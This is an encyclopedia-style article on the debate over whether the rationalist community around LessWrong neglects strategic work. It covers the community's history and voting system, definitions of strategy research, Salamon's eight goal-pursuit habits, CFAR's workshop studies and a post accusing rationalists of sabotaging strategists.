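# The dispute over whether rationalist communities neglect or undermine strategic work

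## The rationalist community and what its members mean by strategy

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and organisations that formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, in the late 2000s. Its members try to form accurate beliefs and act effectively on them, and many think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. They helped to found AI safety, the field that works on reducing that risk. Since about 2010, members and critics have argued over whether the community thinks badly about strategy despite its interest in good thinking. Strategy here means choosing which broad approaches to take toward a goal, given what others will do. The complaint has several versions, some of which conflict. Others make the opposite complaint, that rationalists strategised a great deal and made the danger from AI worse.

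### Origins and organisations

The community's oldest institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predates both blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By its own account, the institute's original purpose was to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had come to think that getting such a system to act on humane values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to what the field later named alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

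The blogs came out of Yudkowsky's frustration with the people he was trying to work with. According to *History of Less Wrong*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, he spent the early 2000s arguing on a mailing list with people who he thought could not reason well enough. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then worked on AI safety directly and made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach reasoning skills first and to find and train safety researchers among the people who learned them. At least for him, teaching rationality was therefore part of a strategy for AI safety. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to seed a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

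His near-daily essays from those years, which readers call the Sequences, are still the community's common background. Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013. Then many core members stopped posting. Some put their time into the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, some put it into new organisations, and several prominent writers, including Scott Alexander with Slate Star Codex, left for their own blogs. After a long decline, a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017, according to LessWrong's short history of itself. The site relaunched late that year and activity recovered, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism.

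In the 2024 reader survey of Alexander's later blog, about 20% of respondents called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic. Sheon Han, who considers the survey the nearest thing to a census of the community, cites it in *Rat Traps* (2024), a fond but critical essay for the magazine Asterisk, to counter outsiders' frequent assumption that rationalists are libertarians.

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded one of the new organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in 2012. It runs workshops meant to teach rationality as a practical skill. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch traces the workshop material to the research on cognitive biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began, and to data from earlier workshops. CFAR is now small, with around eight part-time curriculum developers.

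Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, overlaps with the rationalist community in both people and money. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in effective altruism, explains its two-year grant of $1,035,000 in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. It had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. That was roughly nine-tenths of the combined funding from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (just under $900,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (a little over $670,000). People in AI safety are a third group, since many safety researchers are rationalists or effective altruists and many are neither. Critics do not always say which of the three groups they mean.

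### Two kinds of rationality, and a score

Rationalists use "rationality" for two skills. Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, which members like to describe as having a map that matches the territory. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that achieve one's goals, which members often call "winning". The goals can be anything a person cares about, including other people's welfare, so winning need not come at anyone's expense.

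The formal standard for beliefs is probability theory. Under its rules, for instance, "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" cannot be more probable than "Bill plays jazz", because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. The standard for actions is decision theory, under which a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value by its own preferences. Nobody can do the full calculation for a real decision, so the community's essays and workshops are mostly about approximations and the biases that distort them.

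The two skills usually support each other, but not always. If a placebo works only while a patient believes it is a real drug, that false belief may help her more than the truth would. The more common case, and the one that matters for strategy, is a person with accurate beliefs who never asks what to do about them.

Philosophers define instrumental rationality a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* attributes it to a person insofar as she takes suitable means to her ends. This definition concerns her choices, so she can meet it and still lose through bad luck. "Winning" puts more weight on results, which invites people to judge rationalists by how their lives and projects turn out.

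LessWrong also has a way of keeping score. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. A user's own karma is the sum over everything he or she has written. Votes do not count equally. In a table by jimrandomh and others on the site, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new account and two points from a user with 1,000 karma. A reader can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, whose weight climbs with the voter's karma:

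| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

One member with 25,000 karma can cancel the votes of ten newcomers. A post's karma and age determine how long it stays near the top of the list of recent posts, and the software limits how often a heavily downvoted account may write. The site asks readers to vote up what they want to see more of, which may differ from what they think is right. Since 2022, comments have also had a separate vote for agreement.

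Moderators reserve the front page for posts of broad and lasting interest that try to explain rather than persuade. Discussions of the community itself, and most divisive topics, stay in a "personal blog" category that the default list leaves out. A post accusing rationalists of neglecting strategy is therefore likely to start with fewer readers than a post on probability, whatever its merits, and any reading of its score should take that into account.

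### What counts as strategy

Strategy here means choosing broad approaches, and tactics means choosing how to carry out an approach already chosen. *A case for strategy research* (2019) is the most careful attempt to say which research belongs to each. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote it for Convergence, an organisation that studies strategy for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The article was partly an argument for founding Convergence, so they had a stake in strategy research looking distinct and valuable, but the classification is useful even to someone who doubts the argument.

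The framework has three levels of research, ordered by how directly they guide action. Values research addresses what to care about and produces a high-level goal. Strategy research addresses how best to achieve that goal and produces a plan of narrower goals. Tactics research covers how to execute the plan. Implementation comes next and is no longer research about what to do. Two other kinds of research support all three levels. Informing research examines what the world is like, and improvement research makes the other kinds better by supplying methods, models from other fields and considerations people had missed.

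Suppose a foundation wants to spend money helping farmed animals. Values research covers whether fish matter as much as hens and whether preventing pain matters more than preventing death. If the foundation decides to reduce the total suffering of farmed animals, it could press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, lobby for legislation, or fund the development of cheap meat substitutes. Strategy means choosing among these options, taking into account how farmers, shoppers and legislators would respond. If the foundation picks the company campaigns, tactics research covers which supermarket chain to approach first and whether to open with a private letter or a public protest. Informing research includes counting the hens in cages and checking how many companies kept earlier promises. Improvement research includes working out how to compare suffering across species, or how to estimate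 a campaign's effect when there is no unaffected group to compare it with. Carrying out the campaign, which includes writing the letters, is separate from all this research.

In the example, if most companies turn out to have broken their promises, the foundation should reopen the strategic question, so answers travel up the levels as well as down. Rozendal conceded this to a commenter and said that he and his co-authors had presented a one-way process only for clarity. Rozendal and colleagues also treat the line between strategy and tactics as gradual. They allow for two definitions of strategy research: a narrow one that covers only constructing plans, and a broad one, which they prefer, that also includes the informing and improvement work that plans need. The analyst who spends a year checking company promises is doing strategy research only on the broad definition.

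On this account, people who skip the middle level still follow a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. In a young field, the argument goes, such implicit models are often wrong, because few people have thought about them or had the chance to correct them from experience.

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, gives a wider definition from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He defines strategy as research to inform interventions toward a particular goal, and AI strategy as the part concerned with making AI go better. He includes forecasting and the research side of AI governance. One of his ten approaches to strategy is developing tactics and policies, which Rozendal and colleagues would mostly place a level lower. His procedure for making a plan starts with listing the actors one might affect,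 such as AI companies, governments and suppliers of computing power. The planner then works out what each actor could do, what it would be good for it to do and what its incentives are, and looks for a way to get it to act better.

The number of people "working on strategy" could be several times larger under the widest of these definitions than under the narrowest. For example, a forecaster who estimates when human-level AI will arrive counts as a strategist under Stein-Perlman's definition, but not under the narrow reading of Rozendal and colleagues.

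Both definitions cover only research, but much of the dispute is about decisions. MIRI has made several large ones. In 2017 it took up new, engineering-heavy research directions because its leaders thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. In 2020 those leaders lost confidence that existing research would succeed in time. In 2023 the institute moved much of its effort to addressing a broad audience, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment. Each of these was a strategic choice, regardless of how much research supported it. "Strategic work" is a convenient name for both doing strategy research and making and carrying out such decisions.

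### Six complaints under one name

"Rationalists neglect strategy" can mean at least six things, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The claim that rationalists neglect strategy can be about individuals, meaning that people who study rationality still pick careers, projects and habits without asking what would get them what they want. Stories about one successful or unsuccessful rationalist are very weak evidence for or against this. A good test would compare people who had training, at CFAR for instance, with similar people who did not, since those who sign up for a rationality workshop probably already differ from the people around them.

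Other critics mean that the community treats strategic thinkers badly, by downvoting them, ignoring them or driving them out. Votes and comments are public, so anyone can compare strategic posts with other posts by similarly established authors in the same part of the site. Without that comparison, a low score is very weak evidence, because many posts on every subject get low scores. Testimony from people who left is also evidence, but any other quarrels they had need to be taken into account.

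To show that too few people do strategy research, one has to show that the next researcher would do more good on strategy than on something else, as Rozendal and colleagues argue for existential risk. A low count of researchers and grants is not enough to show this, and the count itself depends on how strategy research is defined.

The complaint about deference is that a field could employ hundreds of strategists and still take its direction from four or five people. Deference here means adopting another person's conclusion without checking the reasons for it. Researchers could ask people in surveys why they hold a view and whether they can reconstruct the argument. Grant records show who controls the money, but even if a few people control it, many others could have reached the same view independently.

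The dispute is also about whether rationalists stayed away from legislation, campaigning and public persuasion for too long. Budgets, job titles and dates would show how far they stayed away. It is harder to judge whether they were wrong to do so, because that depends on whether anyone in power would have listened earlier and on the reasons people had at the time.

Someone who rejects all five of these charges can still think that the strategies themselves were bad. MIRI concedes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", but failure alone is weak evidence, since a sensible plan can fail and a harmful one can go unnoticed. Judging the strategies requires evidence about what AI companies, researchers and funders would have done without the community, and about what its members could have foreseen. People whose plans made things worse did have plans, but they could still have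 neglected strategy if they left those plans unexamined. A critic making both charges therefore has to show that little research informed the decisions that did the damage.

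## The complaint that rationalists do not pursue their own goals strategically

In 2010 a LessWrong member writing as Lionhearted asked why otherwise smart people spend so much time on half-productive things. Lionhearted's example was a man who wants to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, replied in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) that one should expect ineffective effort by default.

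Salamon compares adults who miss their goals to a randomly chosen eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child fails because almost any answer they could write is wrong and nothing steers them toward the few right ones, so there is no need to suppose that the child fears success. She thinks adults fail for the same reason. Most courses of action achieve very little, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough toward the few that work.

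### Eight habits

According to Salamon, people do have goals in a limited sense. They tell themselves and others that they are aiming at something, look for activities that fit that role, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at how it goes. The comedian may well do all of this. Salamon then lists eight further things, lettered (a) to (h), that people do not do automatically.

In May 2026, Chris Lakin wrote a version of the list for "inner work", meaning efforts to improve one's own emotional life. He asked in passing why someone who says he wants to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, a language app. Suppose this learner wants to talk with his wife's parents, who speak Mandarin. If he applied Salamon's habits, he would do roughly the following.

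| Habit | What the learner would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Ask what one is trying to achieve | Decide that he wants to hold a conversation at dinner and does not need to read a newspaper |
| (b) Ask how one could tell, and track progress | Phone his in-laws every month and count how often he falls back on English |
| (c) Become curious about anything that would help | Start to wonder how long this takes most adults and where they get stuck |
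| (d) Gather that information | Ask three people who learned Mandarin as adults what they did |
| (e) Test many methods, including unfamiliar ones | Spend a few weeks each on the app, a tutor and television dramas, and compare the phone calls |
| (f) Put most remaining effort into what works best | Book more lessons if the tutor wins, and keep the app for the bus |
| (g) Check that the goal is really one's own, and settle doubts early | Decide whether dinner conversation is worth several hundred hours |
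| (h) Use surroundings and company to stay motivated | Pay for lessons in advance and speak only Mandarin with his wife on Sundays |

A man who downloads the app and opens it every evening has skipped nearly all of this. He may still learn some Mandarin, but he has no way of knowing whether the app suits him better than a tutor would.

Hearing about the habits is not enough to acquire them. Salamon's explanation is that the part of the mind that reasons in words is much better at abstract reasoning than the part that moves people to act. She knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her and that ice cream is unhealthy, but this knowledge does not by itself change what she feels drawn to do. People can retrain those feelings, for example by walking across the glass floor until it stops being frightening, but they do not do that automatically either.

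Lakin guesses instead that the language learner is optimising for something other than results. If Salamon is right, the man wants to speak Mandarin but has never looked for a good way to learn it, so he should be pleased when a friend finds him a tutor. If Lakin is right, the app already gives him what he wants, perhaps fun and the sense of being a person who is learning Chinese, and he will probably cancel the lessons. Both kinds of people surely exist. Habit (g), checking whether the stated goal is the real one, partly covers the second kind.

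Salamon offered examples but no data. She pointed out that people train for years to make money without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and that people who type all day never try a typing course. She guessed that perhaps 5% of the population could see the use of the eight habits once someone listed them. Applying all eight to every hobby would leave little time for the hobbies themselves, so the list makes sense mainly for important goals. The post's only criticism of LessWrong was that nobody there had taught the pursuit of goals in much detail.

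### Discussing biases instead of correcting them

A sharper complaint came in the leading comment under Salamon's post, by a member who wrote as patrissimo. He criticized the other comments, which mostly debated how intelligent people are and seldom proposed a way to improve. He thought LessWrong was more interested in "the fun of debating and analyzing biases" than in the dull trial and error of correcting them, and that an hour on a good productivity site would teach more instrumental rationality. Within days he expanded the comment into an essay, *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010).

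Patrissimo's essay defines "Work", with a capital letter, as time spent forcing one's attention onto the tasks one has decided will best serve one's goals. He thinks most people struggle to direct their attention and can only get better at it by practising. LessWrong is a stream of short, entertaining posts that people read when they want a break, so reading it exercises the opposite habit. Readers also count the time as self-improvement, which makes them less likely to try anything harder. He concludes that the site probably harms someone who really wants to become more rational, but he exempts people who read it for fun and know it.

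He contrasts this with deliberate practice, which research on expertise associates with high skill. Deliberate practice takes effort, is usually not enjoyable, targets the skill itself and often follows a coach's instructions. He wanted groups that met in person under a paid teacher, as martial arts students do, and mostly discussed what members had tried and whether it had worked.

He admits that his case is brief and thinly supported. He kept it that way deliberately because he thinks smart people already argue too much and act too little. He relied on his own experience, a poll of friends, and accounts from people who told him they got useful practice from the community. Everyone in that last group credited local meetups.

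He also disagrees with Salamon about how hard it is to choose the right tasks, although he presents himself as taking up her cause. He says it is "pretty easy" once a person has explicit goals and keeps checking results. Salamon's calculus analogy implies that it is very hard, because effective actions are a tiny share of those available. If he is right, rationalists mainly need discipline and more discussion wastes their time, but if she is right, discussion of which methods work could be useful.

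LessWrong's readers liked both criticisms. Patrissimo reports that Salamon's post entered the site's all-time top ten within a couple of days, and his own essay has 158 points. But upvoting a call to practise is much easier than practising. Some members also preferred that LessWrong stick to clear thinking, which few other sites taught, and leave productivity to the many sites that already covered it. The reply was that the future depends on people who can both see what needs doing and do it.

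Yudkowsky eventually conceded much of the complaint, in a passage that Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, quotes in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had used big, abstract problems that are hard to practise on as his examples, and had not realised that practice was the main difficulty. He also thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action.

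### Whether rationalists win

"Rationalists should win" began as a remark about decision theory, meaning that if one agent predictably ends up better off than another, its way of choosing is more rational. Many readers took it as a promise about careers, money and happiness, and by 2018 members of the community were arguing at length over whether it had been kept.

People who made this complaint argued that someone with unusually accurate beliefs should be able to profit from the stock market and from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Yet rationalists did not dominate either one. Members also did not post many accounts of their own successes on LessWrong, though they might have been expected to, since they wrote about so much else.

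This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Prediction markets at the time were small and awkward to use. For most people, the sensible way to invest in shares is to buy an index fund and hold it, which gives them nothing worth posting about. People who are doing well also have less reason to use a forum, and a post about one's own success tends to look like boasting.

A better objection is that critics use the wrong comparison group, though this does not show that rationality training works. The relevant comparison is between how a rationalist's life is going and how it would have gone without LessWrong. Anyone sincerely interested can join, so there is no reason to expect members to match a group selected for talent, and even high-IQ societies are not full of millionaires. Forums about self-improvement also attract people who are struggling. Someone who goes from barely coping to slightly above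 average has gained a great deal but will not impress a stranger. Selection can also make LessWrong look more effective than it is, because it attracts bright, curious people, many of whom would have prospered anyway. One member looked up the people who wrote popular posts in 2009 and found that they were mostly doing well, but admitted that he had no baseline.

Arnold instead replies that rationality, which he defines as the study of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions, is often the wrong tool. Sometimes the way to win is to copy the neighbours and work hard. Rationality helps most where information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate, as in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, in founding a company, or in AI alignment, where people may not get to learn from a catastrophic mistake. He thinks rationalists did well early in the pandemic but then stayed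 in strict lockdown for too long. He also sees no strong reason to believe that LessWrong's members are especially good at winning in general, and says that newcomers who hope to learn this will probably be disappointed.

One commenter, a trader, objected that working out whom to copy, and when, is a large part of rationality. Arnold replied that he does count that skill as part of rationality, and warns only that the years spent learning it may not be worth it.

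His reply answers the complaint that rationalists are not rich, but it is weaker against Salamon's complaint. Comparing salaries before choosing a career takes no special insight, and her habit (d) is largely a matter of asking how other people achieved the same thing. A rationalist who never asks is ignoring common wisdom that would have worked. If rationality is for hard, unfamiliar problems, as Arnold defines it, then the fair test of rationalists is how well they handled problems such as AI risk, where it takes longest to find out who was right.

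Scott Alexander writes in *The Craft And The Codex* that AI alignment has become a scientific field and effective altruism is large and well funded, but that many members feel the art of rationality has made the least progress. A few founders and donors could account for much of the group's success in those two areas, so most members might still be no better than anyone else at pursuing their own goals.

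### What CFAR measured

CFAR was the main attempt to teach the skill. Its standard workshop lasted four days and usually had about 30 participants and ten instructors, according to *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight*. Much of the teaching addressed the gap Salamon had described between knowing and wanting. In *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality* (2013), Julia Galef explains that many of the techniques coordinate explicit and implicit systems of thought. For instance, a participant who knows explicitly that talking to a stranger is not dangerous might learn to believe it implicitly too. Three large funders had given CFAR more than $5.4 million by June 2022, according to figures on the EA Forum.

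In 2012, CFAR ran a small randomised trial, admitting 15 applicants at random to its early workshops and keeping 17 others as controls. A year later, it found no upward trend in income, happiness or exercise, but it did find increases on brief measures of emotional stability and general self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to handle problems. A trial this small is likely to detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger, which would be enormous for a short course. CFAR also measured many outcomes, so one or two positive results could easily have been luck. Its staff knew these limits in advance and ran the trial mainly to find out what to test later.

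The larger study had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys, who worked for CFAR as a research associate, compared participants' answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The workshops took place between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27. Keys reports each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 62nd.

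| Measure | Change after about a year (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
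| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about biases, flaws and strategies | 0.02 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures on the full list, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one, so something other than luck changed the answers, though it is much less clear that the workshop was the cause.

Almost all the evidence is self-reported, and the better answer was usually obvious. Keys says readers should put less weight on the two largest effects for this reason. The workshop taught that planning for obstacles is wise and that emotions should serve one's goals, so participants may have learned which answer to give. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, which is a better check.

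The 61 people who never answered the second survey may have gained less. If none of them changed, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table. Keys thinks that is too pessimistic. He made an extra effort to reach people from the two latest workshops, raised their response rate to 88%, and found the same average improvement in that group as in the whole sample.

People might also have improved without any workshop. Conscientiousness rises with age among people in their twenties, but only by about 0.03 a year, much less than the 0.24 Keys found. Participants who waited longer between surveys did not improve more, which counts against steady growth as the explanation.

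But that check does not help with people who sign up when their lives are going unusually badly and then recover, because they could recover within a few months. Keys's evidence on this point was a poll of five CFAR staff members, who guessed on average that participants arrive in a slightly better state than usual. Their guesses ranged from −4 to +3 on a scale from −10 to 10. A randomised control group would have dealt with this problem, but CFAR decided against one because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

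Even at face value, the results bear on only some of Salamon's habits. On three of the four questions in the measure of effective approaches to projects, participants reported improvement: they planned specific tasks more, planned more for obstacles and finished more of what they had started. They did not report a significant increase on the fourth, finding out how other people had handled similar projects, which is close to habit (d). The number of conversations they had about strategies for becoming more effective did not change either. They tried new techniques more often, once every 22 days instead of every 30, and a larger share of those techniques worked, which fits habit (e). By their own account, participants carried out their projects better and felt better about them, but the results are little evidence of whether they chose better projects. Their income did not rise over the year,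 but a year is too short to tell, especially for people in their twenties.

### Salamon's account of what went wrong

Twelve years after her original post, Salamon wrote *Comment reply* (2022) to explain why CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped toward an art of rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. She calls her explanation personal guesswork and says former colleagues have other views. She also thinks the old workshops did many people real good, partly by introducing them to one another.

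Her main explanation is that CFAR got too little feedback from the outside world. Staff kept techniques that convinced them, that students liked, and that seemed to change students in ways the staff approved of. They gave much less weight to whether a technique helped anyone make long-term progress on a real task. Checking that was slow and unpredictable and impressed nobody at the workshop, so instructors who skipped it tended to get more attention.

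She had hoped that participants' own goals would keep the teaching honest, but for many of those goals, the quickest way to feel progress is to persuade somebody. Doing good science depends on how the world is, but most careers also involve a good deal of reputation-building, which depends partly on other people's impressions.

Salamon had also expected concern about AI to make the work more disciplined, since a person who thinks human survival is at stake should want methods that work, but it mostly made the work less disciplined. Staff could not find out for years whether a workshop had reduced the danger from AI, but they could see right away whether a participant had begun to take the danger seriously or was considering a career in AI safety. She makes an exception for some programmes that supported MIRI's research, where progress on research problems helped show which techniques were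 useful.

Her example is internal double crux, a technique she developed. A person talks with himself, usually for about 90 minutes, to reconcile what he believes in the abstract with what he expects at gut level, until he reaches a view he fully accepts. She based it partly on how mathematicians reread a proof until the result seems obvious. Workshops on AI risk gave it a prominent place largely because it so often persuaded people. In hindsight she suspects that people used it to talk themselves into things. A man she calls Bob had burned out working on AI safety. After a session with her he stopped worrying about the burnout, went back to the work, and burned out again about a year later.

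Salamon adds that mistakes of this kind are hard to notice, because people who change how their minds work must judge the change with the minds they have changed. She has heard from several adults who decided as children never to be angry, usually to avoid being like an angry parent, and only later saw what they had lost by it.

The account deserves some trust, since she is describing her own failures and had little to gain by it. But it is one person's memory, and she chose which stories to tell. A study could test her claim about internal double crux by asking people who used it to make a decision whether they still agreed with that decision later.

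The retrospective is strikingly close to the list from 2010. Asking how one could tell whether a goal has been achieved is habit (b), and tracking which methods work is part of habit (e). CFAR's staff knew the list better than almost anyone, yet by Salamon's account they did too little of either for the goal they cared about most. Keys did follow participants for a year, which is more than many self-help programmes attempt, but his study did not focus on their effect on the world or the quality of their beliefs. CFAR's experience is fairly good evidence for Salamon's original claim that understanding the habits does not instil them.

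CFAR has since resumed its workshops, with a modest pitch. The first reason for attending given in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* is that four days in a big house full of "rationality hobbyists" sounds like a good time.

### Arnold's narrower aim

In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, Arnold draws a related lesson and argues for a narrower goal than "winning, generally." He says that asking whether students are winning in this sense gives a teacher slow and noisy feedback, because so much else affects how a life turns out. A course that aims at success in life also tends to turn into ordinary self-help. He thinks something like this happened to the community, where an emphasis on personal problems attracted people who had them and drew attention away from difficult intellectual problems. He still values what he got from CFAR.

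Arnold's preferred model is *How to Measure Anything*, a book for business people who make decisions worth thousands or millions of dollars. It teaches readers to judge how confident they should be and to work out in advance how much a piece of information would be worth. Arnold wants similar training for research in unfamiliar fields, with exercises that give quick and clear feedback. He has run workshops on planning since 2024.

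Such workshops face a difficulty that the book does not, because a plan for a research career takes years to succeed or fail, while a confidence estimate about a fact can be checked by looking the fact up. Any exercise that gives an answer the same afternoon can only train a substitute for such planning. Participants could get much better at the exercise without getting better at planning, and only their later projects would show whether their planning had improved. The trader who disagreed with Arnold recommended learning from poker and trading, where feedback comes fast, but these have the same drawback for anyone whose goal is in a slower field.

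### A human failing or a rationalist one

Salamon attributed the problem to human nature, and the evidence mostly supports her. The two-finger typist and the learner with his app are ordinary people, and the remedy CFAR tried ran into difficulties that she thinks self-help movements have had since the 1960s. To show that rationalists are worse than other people, a critic would have to compare them with outsiders of similar age, education and occupation on habits like (a) to (h).

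It would be nearly as hard to show that rationalists pursue their goals better than other people as to show that they do it worse. One comparison favours them, but it tests reasoning, using a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because either Anne is married and looking at George, or she is unmarried and Jack is looking at her. Keys reports that 46% of respondents to LessWrong's 2012 census got this right, compared with 14% in the psychology study he took the question from. Nobody knows how much of the difference reflects training and how much reflects who reads LessWrong. Someone can also solve the puzzle and still spend ten years in a career without ever comparing it with others.

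If rationalists have a weakness of their own here, patrissimo's account of it is the most plausible. Unlike most people who neglect their goals, rationalists have an absorbing hobby that feels like working on that problem, and they can easily mistake an evening spent reading about how to choose well for choosing well. His evidence was anecdotal, so how often this happens is unknown, and some of those readers would not have spent the evening on their goals anyway.

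All of these writers, except perhaps Lakin, treat pursuing goals as a skill that people could in principle learn, even if nobody has yet found a reliable way to teach it. Some critics doubt that it can be learned, and see strategists as a separate type of thinker whom the community drives away.

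## The accusation that rationalists sabotage strategists

The angriest statement of that view is *All Rationalists hate & sabotage Strategy without having any awareness of it*, which appeared on LessWrong by October 2025. Its author, a self-described strategist who had read the site for almost a year, thinks strategists and rationalists are two psychological types. Strategists reason from patterns, comparing a situation with history and their own experience to guess roughly how things will go, and they accept many errors. Rationalists reason from validity, checking whether a claim follows from the evidence before they rely on it. The author believes the two styles use different systems in the brain, and that each group therefore misjudges the other. Rationalists find strategists presumptuous and attribute their successes to luck, while strategists find rationalists slow and short-sighted.

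According to the post, the two groups also harm each other. Employers of one type reject applicants of the other, people slander colleagues who reason differently, and forum majorities downvote such people until nobody sees what they wrote. The author says strategists usually suffer more because there are fewer of them. The post names no employer, applicant or earlier thread, so readers cannot check these claims.

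The author also criticises strategists, saying that they often pursue a goal very effectively after getting a basic fact about it wrong, and that some of them tell people education and research are a waste of time. The main charge against rationalists is that they seldom set themselves an external goal, and so end up following their impulses. Setting such a goal is close to the first of Salamon's habits, asking what one is trying to achieve, which Salamon thought almost everyone skips.

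The post ends with a list of seven things a strategist must understand, most of them barely explained. One entry gives a clear example, in which radiation from space flips a bit in a computer's memory. If that happens once in a hundred years, a long-term plan that assumes it never happens could fail catastrophically, so planners should search for rare causes they have left out. The advice is sensible, and few rationalists would object to it.

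### What commenters answered

The leading reply was that most of what the post calls strategy is already part of rationality as LessWrong uses the word, however good or bad individual members are at it. The post's own definition supports this reply, because it describes human strategy as the rules and heuristics people apply when they use knowledge to pursue a goal, which is hard to distinguish from instrumental rationality. By that definition, someone who compares a tutor with a language app is a strategist. It is hard to argue that rationalists hate strategy in this sense when they have written about "winning" for so long.

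Rationalists could still be bad at strategy. The same commenter agreed that the community lacks strategic skill but gave no evidence, and nobody has compared rationalists' strategic skill with that of similar outsiders.

Another commenter asked about goal factoring, which means listing the goals an activity serves and looking for better ways to reach each one. The commenter would recommend it to any rationalist who seemed unaware of their own goals. The author answered that strategists do this automatically, and that rationalists know the technique but don't use it. Salamon's retrospective on CFAR gives the second claim some support, since CFAR's staff taught good habits but applied them too little to their own main goal.

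This commenter's larger objection was that the post gives readers too little to work with. Its author asks them not to demand outside justification, to test the ideas in the real world, and to keep an idea that fails once in 50 trials while looking for a deeper pattern. A rule of thumb that works 49 times out of 50 is excellent, but readers need to know what counts as a trial, and a heading such as "Systems thinking" contains no prediction to test. The author accepted the objection and blamed their own incompetence for the list, but declined to explain further, saying rationalists would lack the motivation to use it.

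### Judgement its holder cannot explain

A better argument for the author's worry doesn't assume two kinds of brain. Suppose a woman who has run 30 local election campaigns reads a plan on LessWrong to win over legislators by sending each of them a 60-page report. She is sure it will fail, but can only explain that it feels like other plans she has seen fail. A man who has never met a legislator then writes three tidy paragraphs in the plan's favour. If readers vote for the better argument, he wins, and they have ignored the best information they had. If this keeps happening, people like her will leave. Those who remain will hear only opinions that come with arguments, and may not notice that anything is missing.

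LessWrong has a norm that could work this way. In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, Yudkowsky borrows an idea from mathematics. A step in a proof is locally valid if steps of that kind never lead from true statements to a false one, and a reader can check this without knowing whether the conclusion is true. He wants people to treat ordinary arguments similarly and to reject a bad argument even when they like its conclusion. The norm is a good defence against wishful thinking. It applies to arguments, though, and the campaigner has hardly offered one. A careful reader would call her argument weak and still think she is probably right, but it is easy to conclude that she is wrong because her argument is weak.

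Psychologists have good evidence that people can know more than they can explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. Klein found that firefighting commanders usually thought of only one option, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they could not fix the first.

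The fire commanders are also evidence against the idea of two separate types of thinker. A commander recognises a pattern and then reasons deliberately about whether the plan will work, so one person uses both styles within about a minute.

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts' successes, and Kahneman their mistakes. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. In their view, it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise appears only under conditions that can be specified.

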